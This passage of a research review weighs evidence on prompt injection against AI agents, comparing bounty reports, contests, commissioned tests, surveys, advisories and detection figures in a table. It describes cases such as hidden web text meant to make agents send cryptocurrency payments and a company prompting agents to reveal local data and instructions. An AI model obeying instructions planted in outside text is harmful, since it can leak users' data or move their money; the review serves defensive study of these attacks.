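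Later reports describe more determined attackers. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

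Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts Check Point observed, according to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026). A detection may be a failed attack or a false alarm. For example, detections would total 1% if the detector correctly flagged 0.2% of prompts and wrongly flagged another 0.8%. The fivefold rise is harder to explain by false alarms, unless Check Point changed its detector or began monitoring different customers.

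Legitimate companies have also used prompt injection. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud said in December 2026 it would stop using prompts to try to get local data and operating instructions from AI agents. The company had done this as part of its measures against abuse.

Surveys count a broader range of incidents than bounty reports do. In Cobalt's survey of 450 security professionals, 19% said their organisation had had an AI security incident, but 44% of those incidents came from employees using AI tools without approval. An employee who pastes a customer list into a public chatbot can cause a serious leak even with no attacker involved.

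### Where the sources agree and differ

| Source | What it counts | Search effort | Who chose the targets | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty reports | Accepted flaws | Rarely known | Hunters, within a company's scope | Outside text reaches private data and tools |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Attempts and successes | 1.8 million attempts | Organisers | Success in 12.7% of sessions |
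| Dziemian and colleagues | Attempts and successes | 272,000 attempts | Organisers | Success in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, by model |
| CyberCX | Tests with a severe finding | Hours not published | Customers | Half of AI tests |
| Cobalt | Findings in tests | Hours not published | Customers | 32% of AI findings high-risk |
| Gomez-Rangel and colleagues | Published advisories | Unknown | Whoever looked for flaws | Mostly ordinary software flaws |
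| Google | Known injection patterns on web pages | Billions of pages searched | Google | Mostly pranks and experiments |
| Check Point Research | Detected injections | Number of prompts not given | Customers, through their use of AI | Nearly 1% of prompts by May 2026 |

Two failure patterns appear in several kinds of evidence. Bounty reports, contests and commissioned tests all include cases of models following instructions in outside text, and people have planted such text on the live web. Missing permission checks appear in bounty reports, commissioned tests and advisories. These sources involve different people and products, so the two patterns are unlikely to result from how bounty hunters choose their targets.

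Bounty hunters and other outside researchers provide almost all the detailed public accounts of how data leaves a hosted product, and of repairs that stop one version of an attack but miss the next. The late 2025 contest checked the agent's actions and final answer in a simulated environment, so it couldn't show that a real browser would load an image from an approved Microsoft service. Penetration testers may well find such routes, but their customers seldom publish the details.

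Bug bounty reports largely omit biased and offensive output, although CyberCX's testers found it and it was common among the 320 incidents in the AI Incident Database. They also omit employees' unapproved use of AI. Flaws in inference frameworks are probably underrepresented too, because a hunter typing into a chatbot usually can't see which framework runs the model.

Some sources appear to disagree because they address different parts of an application. Fredrikson says that models have become much more robust, while the researchers who broke into Copilot again in 2026 complained of too little progress. Both can be right if models now resist more attacks but the software around them keeps gaining new ways to send data out.

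The disagreement about whether injection or ordinary software flaws are the bigger problem may be real. Injection is the largest category in Cobalt's tests and is absent from the three model-specific advisories. But Cobalt's testers were looking for injection in customers' systems, while many people who report open-source flaws start by reading the code. Having both groups examine the same ten applications for the same number of hours would help show whether the disagreement is real.

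It is also unclear how fast real attacks are increasing. Google's search and Check Point's detections cover different channels and mostly different months, so their results could differ because attacks rose rapidly in the spring of 2026 or because attacks are more common in private traffic than on public pages. Repeating Google's search with the same patterns would show whether attacks on the public web had grown as well.
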